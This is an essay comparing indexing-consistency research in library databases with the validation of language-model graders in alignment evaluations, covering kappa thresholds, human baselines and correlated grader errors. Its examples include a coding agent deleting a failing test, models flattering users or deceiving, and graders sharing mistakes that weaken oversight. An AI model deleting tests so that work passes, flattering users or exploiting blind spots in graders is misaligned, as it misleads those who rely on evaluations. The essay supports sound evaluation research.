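Large databases sometimes index the same article twice by mistake. These duplicates are useful because neither indexer knew that anyone would compare the results. *Indexing consistency in MEDLINE* (Funk and Reid, 1983) found 760 of them in 42 journal issues covered by MEDLINE, the medical database of the US National Library of Medicine. Leininger found 60 in PsycINFO, a psychology database, from 1996 to 1998. *Consistency between indexers in the LILAC database* (Moreno Fernández, Izquierdo Alonso and colleagues) found 97 in LILACS, a health literature database with contributions from centres in 27 Latin American and Caribbean countries.

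Other studies have compared institutions that use the same vocabulary. Tonta's *A Study of Indexing Consistency* (1991) examined 82 books on library and information science that the Library of Congress and the British Library had both catalogued with Library of Congress Subject Headings. Reich and Biever's *Indexing Consistency* (1991) examined 236 articles from two agricultural journals. The US National Agricultural Library and the Commonwealth Agricultural Bureaux (CAB) in Britain had both indexed these articles from CAB's 48,000-term thesaurus, which the American library had slightly modified.

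The table gives the overall results. The MEDLINE figure comes from *12 years on* (Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman, 2017), which lists Funk and Reid's results alongside those of other studies. Reich and Biever used Rolling's measure, and the Hooper figures for their samples follow from the average numbers of terms they report.

| Study | Who indexed the documents | Hooper | Rolling |
|---|---|---|---|
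| Funk and Reid, 760 articles | One database | 55.4% | – |
| Leininger, 60 records | One database | 49.0% | 63.3% |
| Moreno Fernández and colleagues, 97 pairs | A network of centres in 27 countries | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Reich and Biever, 51 articles on animal nutrition | Two agencies | about 29% | 45% |
| Reich and Biever, 185 articles on agronomy | Two agencies | about 13% | 24% |
| Tonta, 82 books | Two national libraries | 16% (exact matches) | – |

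Agreement was highest within a single organisation and lowest between separate ones. The same pattern appears inside LILACS, where every centre uses the same thesaurus. Median agreement by Hooper's measure was 50% when both records came from one country and 17% when they came from different countries. Shared training and local habits could explain this, and Moreno Fernández and colleagues suggest that language differences also contribute. The LILACS average is, if anything, too high. The researchers looked for duplicates by searching for the term "Mexico", so nearly every pair had at least that term in common.

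Hurwitz (1969), in *A study of indexer consistency*, designed a test of how much of the disagreement one person would produce alone, which duplicates do not show. Indexers re-indexed book chapters they had indexed four to six months earlier, and other indexers of similar background and experience re-indexed chapters that a colleague had completed. The delay makes indexers less likely to remember their first set of terms. If indexers matched their own earlier work at, say, 60%, then 55% consistency between two people would mostly reflect inconsistency in each person's own choices. If they matched it at 90%, the same 55% would point to real differences between people.

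### Simple tags, main topics and fine distinctions

Agreement in MEDLINE differed widely by kind of term. Mork and colleagues give figures of 74.7% for check tags, 56.6% for place names and 48.2% for the remaining headings. Check tags are a short set of standard labels, such as species, sex and age group, that indexers must consider for every article, so applying them is much like filling in a form. Check tags also had the highest agreement in PsycINFO, at 66.2%.

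In their MEDLINE study, Funk and Reid found that indexers agreed more on an article's central concepts than on its peripheral points. Moreno Fernández and colleagues compare a figure of 61.1% from that study with 36.6% for LILACS. The MEDLINE figure seems to cover central headings only. If so, the comparison is a little unfair to LILACS, because the LILACS figure covers all main terms, central or not.

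Indexers agreed less when they had to make finer distinctions. MEDLINE's indexers can attach a subheading to a heading, as in "Lung/abnormalities" for an article about abnormalities of the lung. Funk and Reid found lower consistency when they counted the heading and subheading together, since two indexers then had to choose the same heading and the same subheading.

The results from PsycINFO, whose indexers mark some terms as major, complicate the rule about central topics. When Leininger compared one indexer's major terms with all the terms the other had assigned, agreement was 49.3%. When she compared major terms only with major terms, it fell to 43.2%, below the figure for all terms. So both indexers sometimes noticed a topic that only one considered important. Model graders could easily show the same pattern, agreeing that an agent deleted a test but not on whether this was the main problem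 with its work.

LILACS also has optional secondary terms, which qualify a main term or record limits such as an age group. Agreement on these was 49.6%, but the researchers had counted a pair as perfect agreement when neither indexer used any secondary terms, which happened in 43 of the 97 pairs. Among the other 54 pairs, agreement was 9.5%. Counting two empty lists as agreement therefore raised the result by a factor of five.

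Consistency also varied with subject matter. In MEDLINE, terms for anatomy, organisms and chemicals appeared more often than expected in the articles with high consistency, while terms for techniques, psychology and health care, among others, appeared more often than expected in those with low consistency. Indexers seem to agree more easily that an article is about the liver than that it is about coping, and most of what alignment evaluations grade is closer to a concept like coping. The length and language of the article made no difference in Funk and Reid's data. In LILACS, documents with an abstract had a median agreement of 33%, compared with 18% for those without, perhaps because an abstract gives both indexers the same summary.

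### Large vocabularies and near-synonyms

Indexers are less likely to choose the same terms when they have more to choose from, according to the research that Golub and colleagues summarise. In Reich and Biever's examples, the agricultural thesaurus had several terms for how plants respond to cold. For one article, the American indexers chose "cold stress" and the British ones "winter hardiness". For another, the Americans chose "winter hardiness" and the British "cold resistance". One agency also used "planting date" where the other used "sowing date". There is little sign in any of these cases that the indexers understood the article differently.

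In Tonta's comparison, agreement between the two national libraries rose from 16% to 36% when partial matches counted. Library of Congress headings are often strings that combine a topic with a place, a period or a form, so under exact matching a difference in one element makes the whole heading a mismatch. Even so, 36% is low for cataloguers using the same list of headings to describe books about their own profession.

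Indexers also disagree when choosing from a short list. PsycINFO's indexers give each record a classification code, which places it in a broad area of psychology. There are far fewer codes than thesaurus terms, but agreement on the codes was only 44.2%. Many documents fit more than one area reasonably well, so two indexers who each have to choose one will not always choose the same one.

Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva tested whether the presentation of a vocabulary matters when its terms stay the same. They built three versions of a Spanish information science vocabulary with 1,436 permitted terms. The first was a plain list that redirected users from synonyms to permitted terms, the second was a thesaurus that showed broader and related terms, and the third added a definition for every term to the thesaurus. Fifty-four students and nine professionals each used one version to index three abstracts.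 The researchers gave half credit for near-matches such as "librarians" and "reference librarians".

| | Plain list | Thesaurus | Thesaurus with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 34.2% | 26.5% | 31.9% |
| Professionals | 55.7% | 31.3% | 23.7% |

The plain list did best in both groups. The thesaurus may have done worse because it gives indexers more ways to arrive at a slightly different term. The effect of the definitions is unclear, since agreement was higher with them among the students but lower among the professionals. Only three professionals used each version, so one unusual person would affect two of the three pairs. Still, Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva describe earlier experiments by Hudon, which also found that definitions did not raise novices' agreement across all the terms they chose, although they helped somewhat with the main term. Teams that write rubrics for model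 graders often respond to disagreement by adding definitions. The research on indexers gives only weak support for this, and merging overlapping labels may work better.

### More terms, less agreement?

Studies usually find that agreement falls as exhaustivity rises. Indexers tend to choose the same first term, for the document's major subject, and to differ more as they add terms.

In Reich and Biever's sample of articles on animal nutrition, each agency assigned between five and six terms on average, and 2.6 of them matched. In their sample of articles on agronomy, each assigned about nine, and 2.2 matched. Almost all the additional terms in the agronomy sample were chosen by only one agency, so agreement by Rolling's measure was 24%, compared with 45% for animal nutrition.

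Averages can hide differences in exhaustivity. Over both samples, the American library assigned an average of 8.2 terms per article and CAB 8.9, but the two agencies rarely assigned the same number of terms to the same article. One might list five species of grass where the other gave only the botanical family, in which case they differed in specificity as well as in the number of terms.

In LILACS, agreement tended to be lower when indexers assigned more terms, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was −0.27 for all terms and −0.39 for main terms, so the number of terms accounts for roughly 7% and 15% of the variation in agreement, respectively.

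Hughes and Rafferty (2011), in *Inter-indexer consistency in graphic materials indexing at the National Library of Wales*, found that agreement tended to be higher where indexers assigned more terms, the opposite of the usual finding. Several of the library's indexers assigned topical terms to the same images, and their agreement ranged from 10.8% to 48.0%. It made little difference whether the image was a photograph. The study was small and took place in one institution, so it cannot overturn the usual finding, but both could plausibly be right.

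The Welsh indexers' lists were short, and each indexer averaged between 2.5 and 4.7 terms per image. Suppose a picture has five obvious subjects and each indexer picks some of them at random. If two indexers pick two each, on average they will share 0.8 of 3.2 distinct terms, for an agreement of 25%. If they pick four each, they will share 3.2 of 4.8, or 67%. If indexers work this way, more exhaustive indexing raises agreement as long as they are still choosing from the same few obvious subjects. Once these run out, each indexer starts to add terms that the other would not think of, and agreement falls.

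The same would apply to a model grader that returns a list of faults. On a transcript with three serious faults, a rubric could produce low agreement if it asks for "the main problem" or if it asks for every fault, however small. Limiting the list to about the number of serious faults in a typical transcript would probably give the highest agreement, though that alone doesn't make it the right limit.

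### Lancaster's four kinds of error

Disagreement does not reveal who was wrong, or whether anyone was. For the errors themselves, Golub and colleagues give a list by Lancaster, whose textbook on indexing is a standard source:

- The indexer assigns more or fewer subjects than the exhaustivity policy calls for.
- The indexer chooses a term at the wrong level of specificity, usually one that is broader than the best available term.
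- The indexer leaves out an important subject.
- The indexer assigns a subject that is obviously incorrect.

What counts as an error of exhaustivity or specificity depends on policy, so indexers at two organisations can disagree while each follows the rules they were given. The National Agricultural Library told its indexers to use the scientific names of crops before harvest and the common names afterwards, contrary to the instructions in the thesaurus. An American indexer who followed this rule would disagree with a British one who followed the thesaurus, without either making a mistake. But omitting an important subject or assigning a plainly wrong term is an error under almost any policy.

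These categories also apply easily to grading the coding agent that deleted a failing test. A grader that misses the deletion has omitted an important subject, and one that wrongly reports that the agent stole data has assigned an incorrect one. A grader that reports only "misconduct" has been too general, and one that also criticizes the agent's spelling may have been too exhaustive. Any of these errors would lower agreement with a careful grader, but they would affect an evaluation of honesty very differently.

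Error rates vary greatly between terms. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* (2026) collects several for medical literature. The National Library of Medicine's human indexers missed only about 3% of articles on randomised controlled trials, and about 5% of the articles were wrongly identified as such trials. Both human and automatic methods did much worse on narrower labels. Of the articles labelled "Overdiagnosis", 26.8% were about something else, such as misdiagnosis or overtreatment. Of those labelled as adaptive clinical trials, in which researchers change the design as results come in, 46.7% were mislabelled. Researchers may have chosen these terms because they already suspected a problem, so the rates may not be typical of the whole vocabulary. But they suggest that a grader's good record on a common, well-defined label is weak evidence of how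 well it will perform on a rare and subtle one.

### Machines as indexers

*The HIVE Impact* (White, Willis and Greenberg, 2012) suggests that a program that proposes terms may make human indexers more consistent. In the study, 31 librarians and other information professionals described scientific records, first in their own words and then with controlled terms that a program suggested. However, participants gained the suggestions and the controlled vocabulary at the same time, and the vocabulary alone would probably have helped. Two people can also agree because they accepted the same poor suggestion, and White and colleagues warn that consistency alone does not measure quality.

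The same problem affects comparisons between machines and people. Since 2002 the National Library of Medicine has had a program called the Medical Text Indexer, which suggests terms using the words of an article, the indexing of similar articles and some machine learning. In the year ending in November 2014, its agreement with human indexers was 40.9% by Hooper's measure, across 673,125 articles. In a group of journals where it did particularly well, agreement was 54.0%, almost the same as the 55.4% between two human indexers in 1983. But in those journals the program produced the first list and a person then corrected it, so some of the agreement must come from terms the person left in place. Indexers of other journals could also see the program's suggestions, and by 2014 they consulted them for 62% of articles.

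The library moved to automatic indexing for all MEDLINE records in 2022, with people reviewing some results. Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, examined a sample of records from early 2023 and judged that the algorithm's headings represented the main concepts in only 53% of them. Missing a main concept is what Lancaster calls an error of omission. Wilson (2025), in *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, also found plainly incorrect terms. Of 1,705 records the system had indexed under *Malus*, the genus of apple trees, 135 (7.9%) were not about apples or apple trees, most often because the word appeared in a simile or metaphor. Two copies of the same program would both make this mistake, which a human indexer would be unlikely to make.

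The German National Library's combined language models achieved an F1 score of 0.382 from titles, which is roughly comparable to human scores on Rolling's measure. It is well below the 63% for two PsycINFO indexers but within the 24% to 45% that Reich and Biever found for two professional agencies. The comparison is loose because the German vocabulary is far larger and the human indexers did not have to work from titles alone. The proper benchmark would be a second librarian who indexed the same books without seeing the first librarian's terms.

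Without that benchmark, a low score against one librarian's list could mean that the model chose bad terms or that it chose good ones the librarian had left out. Golub and colleagues cite three studies in which older automatic tools assigned many unsuitable terms but also found, on average, one suitable term per document that the human indexers had missed. Such omissions may be why the German National Library's system ranked higher in the 2025 LLMs4Subjects contest when experts judged its terms directly.

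## The view that agreement is usable evidence of quality

Having subject experts rate index terms, as the German National Library did in its tests, is too expensive for most organisations to do routinely. It is much cheaper to have a second person index the same documents and check whether the two lists match, because nobody has to decide which terms are right. Database producers therefore often measured consistency and treated it as a sign of quality. *Indexing consistency, quality and efficiency* (Rolling, 1981) examined this practice.

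Rolling distinguished consistency from quality (whether the terms accurately represent the document) and effectiveness (whether a search retrieves the document every time it is relevant). As Golub and colleagues summarise the argument, the three do not necessarily vary together, but consistency can still serve as a working measure for a database that has no gold standard. A database producer whose consistency falls from one year to the next has a reason to look at the indexing, even without knowing how good it was to begin with.

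### Why correct indexers should agree

Soergel's *Indexing and retrieval performance*, a logical analysis from 1994, makes a stronger version of the case. It treats correctness and consistency as separate properties of indexing. According to Golub and colleagues, who include Soergel, the argument is that high consistency is necessary but not sufficient for high correctness. If a book has one correct set of terms, two indexers who both find it will produce identical lists, so if their lists differ, at least one of them has made a mistake.

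Inconsistency therefore limits how good the work can be. When two graders give different yes-or-no labels to a transcript, one of them is wrong. If they agree on 80% of transcripts, their error rates add up to at least 20%, so at least one of them is wrong on 10% or more. A similar limit applies to lists of terms. The shortfall from 100% on Hooper's measure behaves like a distance, so the gap between two lists cannot be larger than the sum of their gaps from the correct list. Two indexers who agree at 40% are 60 points apart, so at least one of them would score 70% or less against the correct list.

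High agreement sets no such limit, since two graders who agree on 80% of transcripts could be wrong about all of them (the objection Cooper raised in 1969). To count it as a good sign, we also have to assume that the graders make their mistakes independently. Suppose each grader labels a share p of the items correctly. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

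Graders who are right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of items, and graders who are right 95% of the time would agree on about 90%. Someone who observes 90% agreement can therefore infer an accuracy of about 95%, provided the graders are better than chance. The inference is stronger in subject indexing, where there are thousands of wrong terms to choose from. Two indexers making independent errors would rarely pick the same wrong term, so the terms they share are probably correct.

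Treating agreement as evidence of quality assumes that there is a correct answer. Svenonius and McGarry tested that assumption in 1993 for Library of Congress Subject Headings. They hypothesized that assigning headings has a "clear-cut right and wrong" at least 80% of the time. According to *Consistency in Knowledge Organization*, they studied 100 books and concluded that objective assignment is possible. They recommended better links between related headings, more notes on what each heading covers, and better training. These recommendations make sense if disagreement is a defect that libraries can fix.

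Thomas Mann went further in 1997, holding that cataloguers who fully understand the headings should be able to choose the correct one every time (reported in Steele, 2011). Where several headings seem suitable, the rule of specific entry is supposed to settle the choice by favouring the one that fits the subject most exactly.

These claims imply that two national libraries with competent cataloguers and the same list of headings should agree most of the time. In Tonta's comparison they agreed on 16% of headings, or 36% when partial matches counted. Mann could reply that the cataloguers had made many mistakes, and that the low figure was useful because it revealed them. But Steele asks whether such inconsistency comes from wrong headings or from disagreement about which of several right headings to use, and we cannot tell which from the percentage alone. Low agreement is a good reason to examine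 the records, but it is weaker evidence of error than Soergel's argument suggests.

### Human agreement as the target for a machine

Medelyan and Witten found a way to use consistency without settling which terms are correct. In 2006 they tested an indexing program with the usual measures, precision and recall, but also proposed a different standard. As Golub and colleagues describe it, the aim was for a program to agree with a group of indexers as well as the indexers agree with each other. This standard, the human-level criterion, seems fair because nobody could reasonably expect a program to match one librarian's list exactly when a second librarian would not.

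A program can come close to this target and still index badly. For some journals, the National Library of Medicine's program agreed with human indexers almost as well as two humans had agreed with each other in 1983, partly because the indexers started from the program's list. But Amar-Zifkin and colleagues later found that the library's automatic indexing often missed an article's main concepts. The comparison is loose because the journals and years differ, but it suggests that two sources of indexing can have similar agreement scores even when one makes much more serious mistakes.

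Alignment researchers now use the human-level criterion widely, usually without citing any work on indexing. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for behaviour that could encourage unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, such as flattering users, claiming to have feelings or failing to disclose that it is an AI. Claude Opus 4.6 graded each reply against one written requirement at a time. To check the grader, six people labelled 90 replies, with two people labelling each one. The grader agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). Huang and colleagues concluded that the grader agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

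*SciIntBench* applied the criterion to a simpler question, whether a model refused to help with research misconduct. The three people who checked its labels had pairwise kappas of 0.852 to 0.894. The two model graders scored 0.857 and 0.868 against the people's consensus. In the study of chatbots' replies to users with signs of psychosis, two people reached a kappa of 0.80. Three model graders scored 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 against the labels those two people settled on, and the models' majority vote scored 0.74.

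A consensus is easier to match than a single person because it removes some individual mistakes. Suppose that three people and a grader each label 90% of yes-or-no items correctly and make their mistakes independently. The grader will agree with any one person on 82% of items but with the majority of the three on 88%, even though the grader is no more accurate than any of them. A fair test would compare the grader with individuals. In *SciIntBench*, the kappas between one grader and one person ranged from 0.804 to 0.922, so the graders still did about as well as people, though less clearly so in some pairings.

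### Graders that agree with each other

Agreement between two models is even cheaper to measure than agreement with people, and some researchers report it as evidence too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of agreement. Its benchmark measures emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated requests. A Meta model and an OpenAI model graded nearly five million responses for eight kinds of behaviour.

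The average kappa between the two graders was 0.80. It was lowest for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), at 0.61, and above 0.88 for four behaviours, including discrimination. The graders' average kappas with human labels were only 0.59 and 0.60, and the order of the behaviours was different. Their kappas with human labels were 0.61 and 0.68 on sycophancy, slightly above their averages, and 0.61 and 0.57 on discrimination. Someone who used agreement between graders to choose results for human review would have picked sycophancy and passed over discrimination, even though the graders matched human labels no better on discrimination.

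The human-labelled sample deliberately included many difficult responses, but these do not seem to explain the lower figures. When Domingues and colleagues reweighted the labels they had used to choose the graders, so that these reflected the ordinary mix of responses, agreement fell further, from 0.740 to 0.585 for one grader and from 0.624 to 0.525 for the other. The reweighted figures are imprecise, since they carry about as much information as 35 labels.

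*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) also studied emergent misalignment, but checked its grader without human labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini scored the same 100 completions for alignment on a scale from 0 to 10. Krippendorff's alpha between them was 0.627, and their scores differed by an average of 2.27 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 was far more consistent with itself. It gave 94% of the completions the same score in all three runs, and its intraclass correlation was 0.977, which means that roughly 98% of the variation in its scores came from differences between completions rather than between runs.

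Schreiber and Goldstein say this self-consistency partly compensates for the low alpha. It does rule out a grader that gives different scores on every run, which could not be trusted. But if one grader's scores barely vary between runs, the disagreement between the two models must come mostly from a stable difference in how they score, unless the other grader was erratic. One such difference is that GPT-4.1-mini gave a score of 0 or 10 to 81% of the completions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 39%.

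The table brings together the agreement figures from these evaluations. All are kappas except the last, which is an alpha.

| Evaluation | Human-labelled sample | Between people | Graders and people | Between graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 90 replies | 0.76 | 0.71, 0.72, 0.60 | 0.49 to 0.72 |
| *SciIntBench* | 1,000 responses | 0.85 to 0.89 | 0.86, 0.87 (consensus) | 0.94 |
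| Psychosis study | 64 responses, seven questions each | 0.80 | 0.75, 0.68, 0.56 (consensus) | 0.51 to 0.70 |
| Domingues and colleagues | About 22 responses per behaviour | – | 0.59, 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | None | – | – | 0.63 |

### The thresholds of 0.67 and 0.80

Schreiber and Goldstein describe their alpha as just below the "conventional" threshold of 0.667. This threshold, and a stricter one of 0.80, come from content analysis, in which researchers sort the contents of newspapers, broadcasts and other texts into categories. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advised in a 1980 textbook that researchers should rely on variables with a reliability above 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.67 and 0.80. Krippendorff and colleagues had adopted these levels as a working policy in a study of television violence, without deriving them from any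 theory. Krippendorff later wrote that the right level depends on how serious a wrong conclusion would be.

Many papers on model graders instead use a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, which labels a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called these divisions arbitrary. The two conventions can give opposite impressions of the same data. On Schreiber and Goldstein's 100 completions, alpha is below the minimum for even tentative conclusions, but a weighted kappa of 0.651, calculated after sorting the scores into three bands, counts as substantial agreement.

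No fixed kappa threshold can show that a grader is accurate enough, because the same grader can pass on one sample and fail on another. Suppose two graders each mislabel 5% of transcripts, independently and regardless of the right answer. They will agree on 90.5% of transcripts however many are deceptive, but their kappa will be 0.81 if half the transcripts are deceptive and 0.45 if only 5% are.

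Passing the threshold does not guarantee an accurate total either. If one grader flags 10 of 100 transcripts and another flags the same 10 plus four more, their kappa is also 0.81, but the second grader's estimate of how often the model deceives is 40% higher. That difference could decide whether a developer releases a model. The thresholds are therefore most useful as a warning. A low alpha on a reasonably balanced sample is a reason to revise the rubric or examine the grader.

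### When human agreement is a poor standard

The human-level criterion avoids arbitrary thresholds, but it is only as good as the human agreement behind it. Even where that agreement is fairly high, a small gap in agreement can hide a larger gap in accuracy. If a grader is right with probability m and a person with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, then

agreement = mq + (1 − m)(1 − q)

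Agreement between two people gives an estimate of q, and agreement between the grader and people then gives m. The next table applies this to Huang and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4.6. The table also includes a later check in which people labelled 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine requirements. The estimated error rates hold only if each reply has a correct label and if people and graders make mistakes independently, at the same rate on good and bad replies.

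| Replies | Agreement between people | Agreement between grader and people | Implied human error | Implied grader error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 90 | 88.9% | 86.7% | 6% | 8% |
| Later 180 | 86.7% | 82.2% | 7% | 12% |
| The 20 on flattery | 90.0% | 70.0% | 5% | 28% |

On the original 90 replies, the grader looks almost as good as a person by either measure, but on flattery it would make about five times as many mistakes. The other two graders did even worse on flattery, with 65% agreement each, and Huang and colleagues concluded that deciding whether praise is excessive was the hardest judgment in the rubric to automate. A team checking whether its model flatters users should not accept the grader because of the pooled result. On some other requirements, such as whether a model expresses emotion, the grader agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other.

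When people agree less, the criterion becomes easier to meet and less informative. If people label 95% of items correctly, they will agree with each other on about 90% of them. They will agree with a coin-tossing grader on 50% and with a perfect grader on 95%, a range wide enough to tell good graders from bad ones. If people are right only 70% of the time, they will agree with each other on 58% of items, with a coin-tossing grader on 50% and with a perfect one on 70%. A grader could then reach the human level with only eight points more agreement than a coin. A kappa below 0.80 would also be weak evidence against the grader, since even a perfect grader would have a kappa of only about 0.40 with such people if the labels were balanced.

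The comparison also depends on who the annotators are. Those in the psychosis study had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so a grader that matches them might still not satisfy a psychiatrist. Huang and colleagues used annotators from their own research group, who may agree with each other more than strangers would, as indexers within one organisation do. That would make the human level of agreement harder for a grader to reach. But they had also revised the rubrics until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own reading of the requirements, which probably gave this grader an advantage over the others.

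Small samples limit several of these results. Agreement of 88.9% on 90 replies is compatible with a true figure from about 81% to 94%, so we cannot conclude that the grader is as good as a person, only that any difference is not obvious. The three pairs of annotators had kappas of 0.63, 0.70 and 0.93 on 30 replies each, so the "human level" would have looked quite different if only one pair had taken part. Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 as an alternative grader. Its kappa with people was 0.60 on the original 90 replies and 0.44 on the later 180, although the mix of requirements may account for some of the drop.

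The results for single behaviours are weaker still. People agreed on 18 of the 20 flattery replies, which is compatible with a true rate from 70% to 97%. Domingues and colleagues report a kappa of 0.30 between each of their graders and people on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 95% confidence interval for one of these kappas runs from −0.03 to 0.63, a range that includes both no better than chance and what Landis and Koch call substantial agreement.

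Detecting a five-point shortfall from human agreement of about 89% would take roughly 700 items if the two figures came from separate samples, and probably fewer if they came from the same one. *SciIntBench*, with 1,000 responses, is the only one of these evaluations with a sample that large, but its figure describes refusals in general. Getting the same assurance for each of nine requirements would take several thousand human labels.

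## The view that graders can agree and still be wrong

The classic objection to using agreement as evidence of quality comes from Cooper's *Is interindexer consistency a hobgoblin?* (1969). Cooper stated two hypotheses about how consistency might be connected to quality, then refuted both with a single counterexample. The relationship between consistency and successful retrieval was subtler than expected, and Cooper concluded that consistency figures would be of little use for judging quality until someone derived equations for that relationship.

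An invented example, not Cooper's own, shows how such a counterexample can work. A public library gives each book one subject term, and its catalogue does not link "heart attack" to "myocardial infarction". Of the readers who want a book on the condition, 70% search for "heart attack" and 30% for "myocardial infarction".

| How the indexers choose | Two indexers agree | Searches that find a given book |
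|---|---|---|
| Always "myocardial infarction" | 100% | 30% |
| Either term, by coin toss | 50% | 50% |
| Always "heart attack" | 100% | 70% |

The coin-tossing indexers are the least consistent, yet readers find more of the books than they would if every indexer used the medical term. Replacing the coin tosses with a rule would double consistency, but retrieval could get better or worse depending on which term the library chose.

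The equations are simple in this case. If each indexer chooses "heart attack" with probability p, and a share q of readers search for it, then

consistency = p² + (1 − p)²

success = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The readers' habits, q, appear only in the equation for success, so a study of indexers alone cannot measure them. Measuring agreement between model graders has the same problem, because agreement does not show which labels are right.

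Indexers who copy from titles are a more realistic case. *Consistency in Knowledge Organization* suggests that indexers may agree on poor terms because someone taught them bad principles. Two librarians who indexed the German book on research ethics from its title alone would probably agree on most terms and both leave out "research process". Similarly, two graders that read only the coding agent's final message would both miss the deleted test.

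All of this is compatible with Soergel's claim that correct indexing has to be consistent. But two indexers who take the same shortcut will also agree, so consistency can be necessary for correctness without being sufficient.

### Accuracy when graders share mistakes

Two graders that each give the right yes-or-no label to 80% of transcripts will agree on 68% if their mistakes are independent, as in the previous section's calculation. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on 100%. If they never make a mistake on the same transcript, they agree on only 60%. This last pair has the lowest agreement but is the most useful to a researcher, because every mistake shows up as a disagreement that someone can check.

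In general, if both graders have accuracy p and the correlation between their errors is ρ (0 for independent mistakes, 1 for identical ones), then

agreement = 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

The same observed agreement can therefore come from graders of very different accuracy. The table shows what 90% agreement implies, assuming the graders are no worse than chance.

| Correlation between errors | Accuracy implied by 90% agreement |
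|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 0.7 | 79% |
| 0.8 | 50% |

Two graders with a correlation of 0.8 could agree 90% of the time and still be no more accurate than a coin flip. Kappa doesn't solve this problem, since two graders that make identical mistakes still have a kappa of 1.

### Evidence that language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. When both models were wrong, more accurate models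 were more likely to choose the same wrong answer.

Random choice is a weak baseline, however. Exam writers make wrong options tempting, so people who got these questions wrong would probably often choose the same wrong options too. The answer key may also contain errors, in which case two models that appear to share a mistake may both be right. This could explain part of the trend with accuracy, since errors in the key make up a larger share of a very accurate model's apparent mistakes.

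Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, which is closer to grading. The models' differences from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65, even between models from different companies. This probably overestimates how much error the models share, because any mistake in a human rating makes both models appear wrong in the same direction.

When a label is yes or no, two graders that are both wrong have necessarily given the same label. What matters then is how often they are wrong on the same items. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of this called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

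CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

CAPA has the same form as kappa, but its expected agreement is the rate at which independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For two graders with 80% accuracy, that rate is 68%, so if they agree on 84% of items, CAPA is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5. For two equally accurate graders with yes-or-no labels, CAPA equals the correlation ρ in the formula above. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer, so that two models that barely favor different answers do not count as disagreeing completely.

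Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared only models from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

They then tested whether similarity affects grading. Nine models, working without an answer key, graded 39 models' free-text answers to exam questions. The graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

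According to Kim and colleagues, this happens because a grader without an answer key accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and rejects a right answer if it would have got the question wrong. In their data, graders therefore overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. An alignment evaluation that uses an older model to grade a newer one could have the same problem when the verdict depends on facts, such as whether a claim in a report is false.

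### A rough check on alignment graders

Most of this evidence comes from exams. For alignment evaluations, the agreement figures in the previous section allow a rough check. If people and graders all make mistakes independently of one another, the kappa between two graders should be about

(first grader's kappa with people × second grader's kappa with people) / kappa between people

If graders agree more than the formula predicts, that suggests they share mistakes. For *SciIntBench*, which tests whether models respect research integrity, the formula gives about 0.85 (0.86 × 0.86 / 0.87), using the midpoints of the reported ranges. The actual kappa between the two graders was 0.94, which suggests some shared error. For the three graders in Huang and colleagues' test of unhealthy attachment to chatbots, the formula gives 0.56 to 0.67, and the actual figures ranged from 0.49 to 0.72. These figures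 show no clear sign of shared error, but 90 replies are too few to rule it out.

Domingues and colleagues found that their two graders had a kappa of 0.80 with each other but only about 0.60 with human labels. The graders may have shared mistakes, but graders with independent mistakes would produce the same figures if the human labels were noisy enough, with a kappa of about 0.44 between two people. Domingues and colleagues do not report agreement between people, so we cannot tell which explanation is right. This is a good reason for any team that validates a grader to have two people label at least part of the sample.

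### What shared mistakes do to a majority vote

Some researchers use a jury of graders and take the majority label, in the hope that mistakes will cancel out. This works well if the mistakes are independent. If three graders are each 80% accurate, their majority label would be right about 90% of the time, and with five graders it would be right about 94% of the time.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested a model of voting that allows for correlated errors. In this model, each item has its own probability that a grader will label it correctly. These probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where p is average accuracy and s = 1/ρ − 1. As the correlation ρ rises, the items divide into easy ones that nearly every grader gets right and hard ones that nearly every grader gets wrong, so voting changes little. The table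 applies the model to graders with 80% accuracy.

| Correlation between errors | One grader | Jury of three | Jury of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 84% | 85% |
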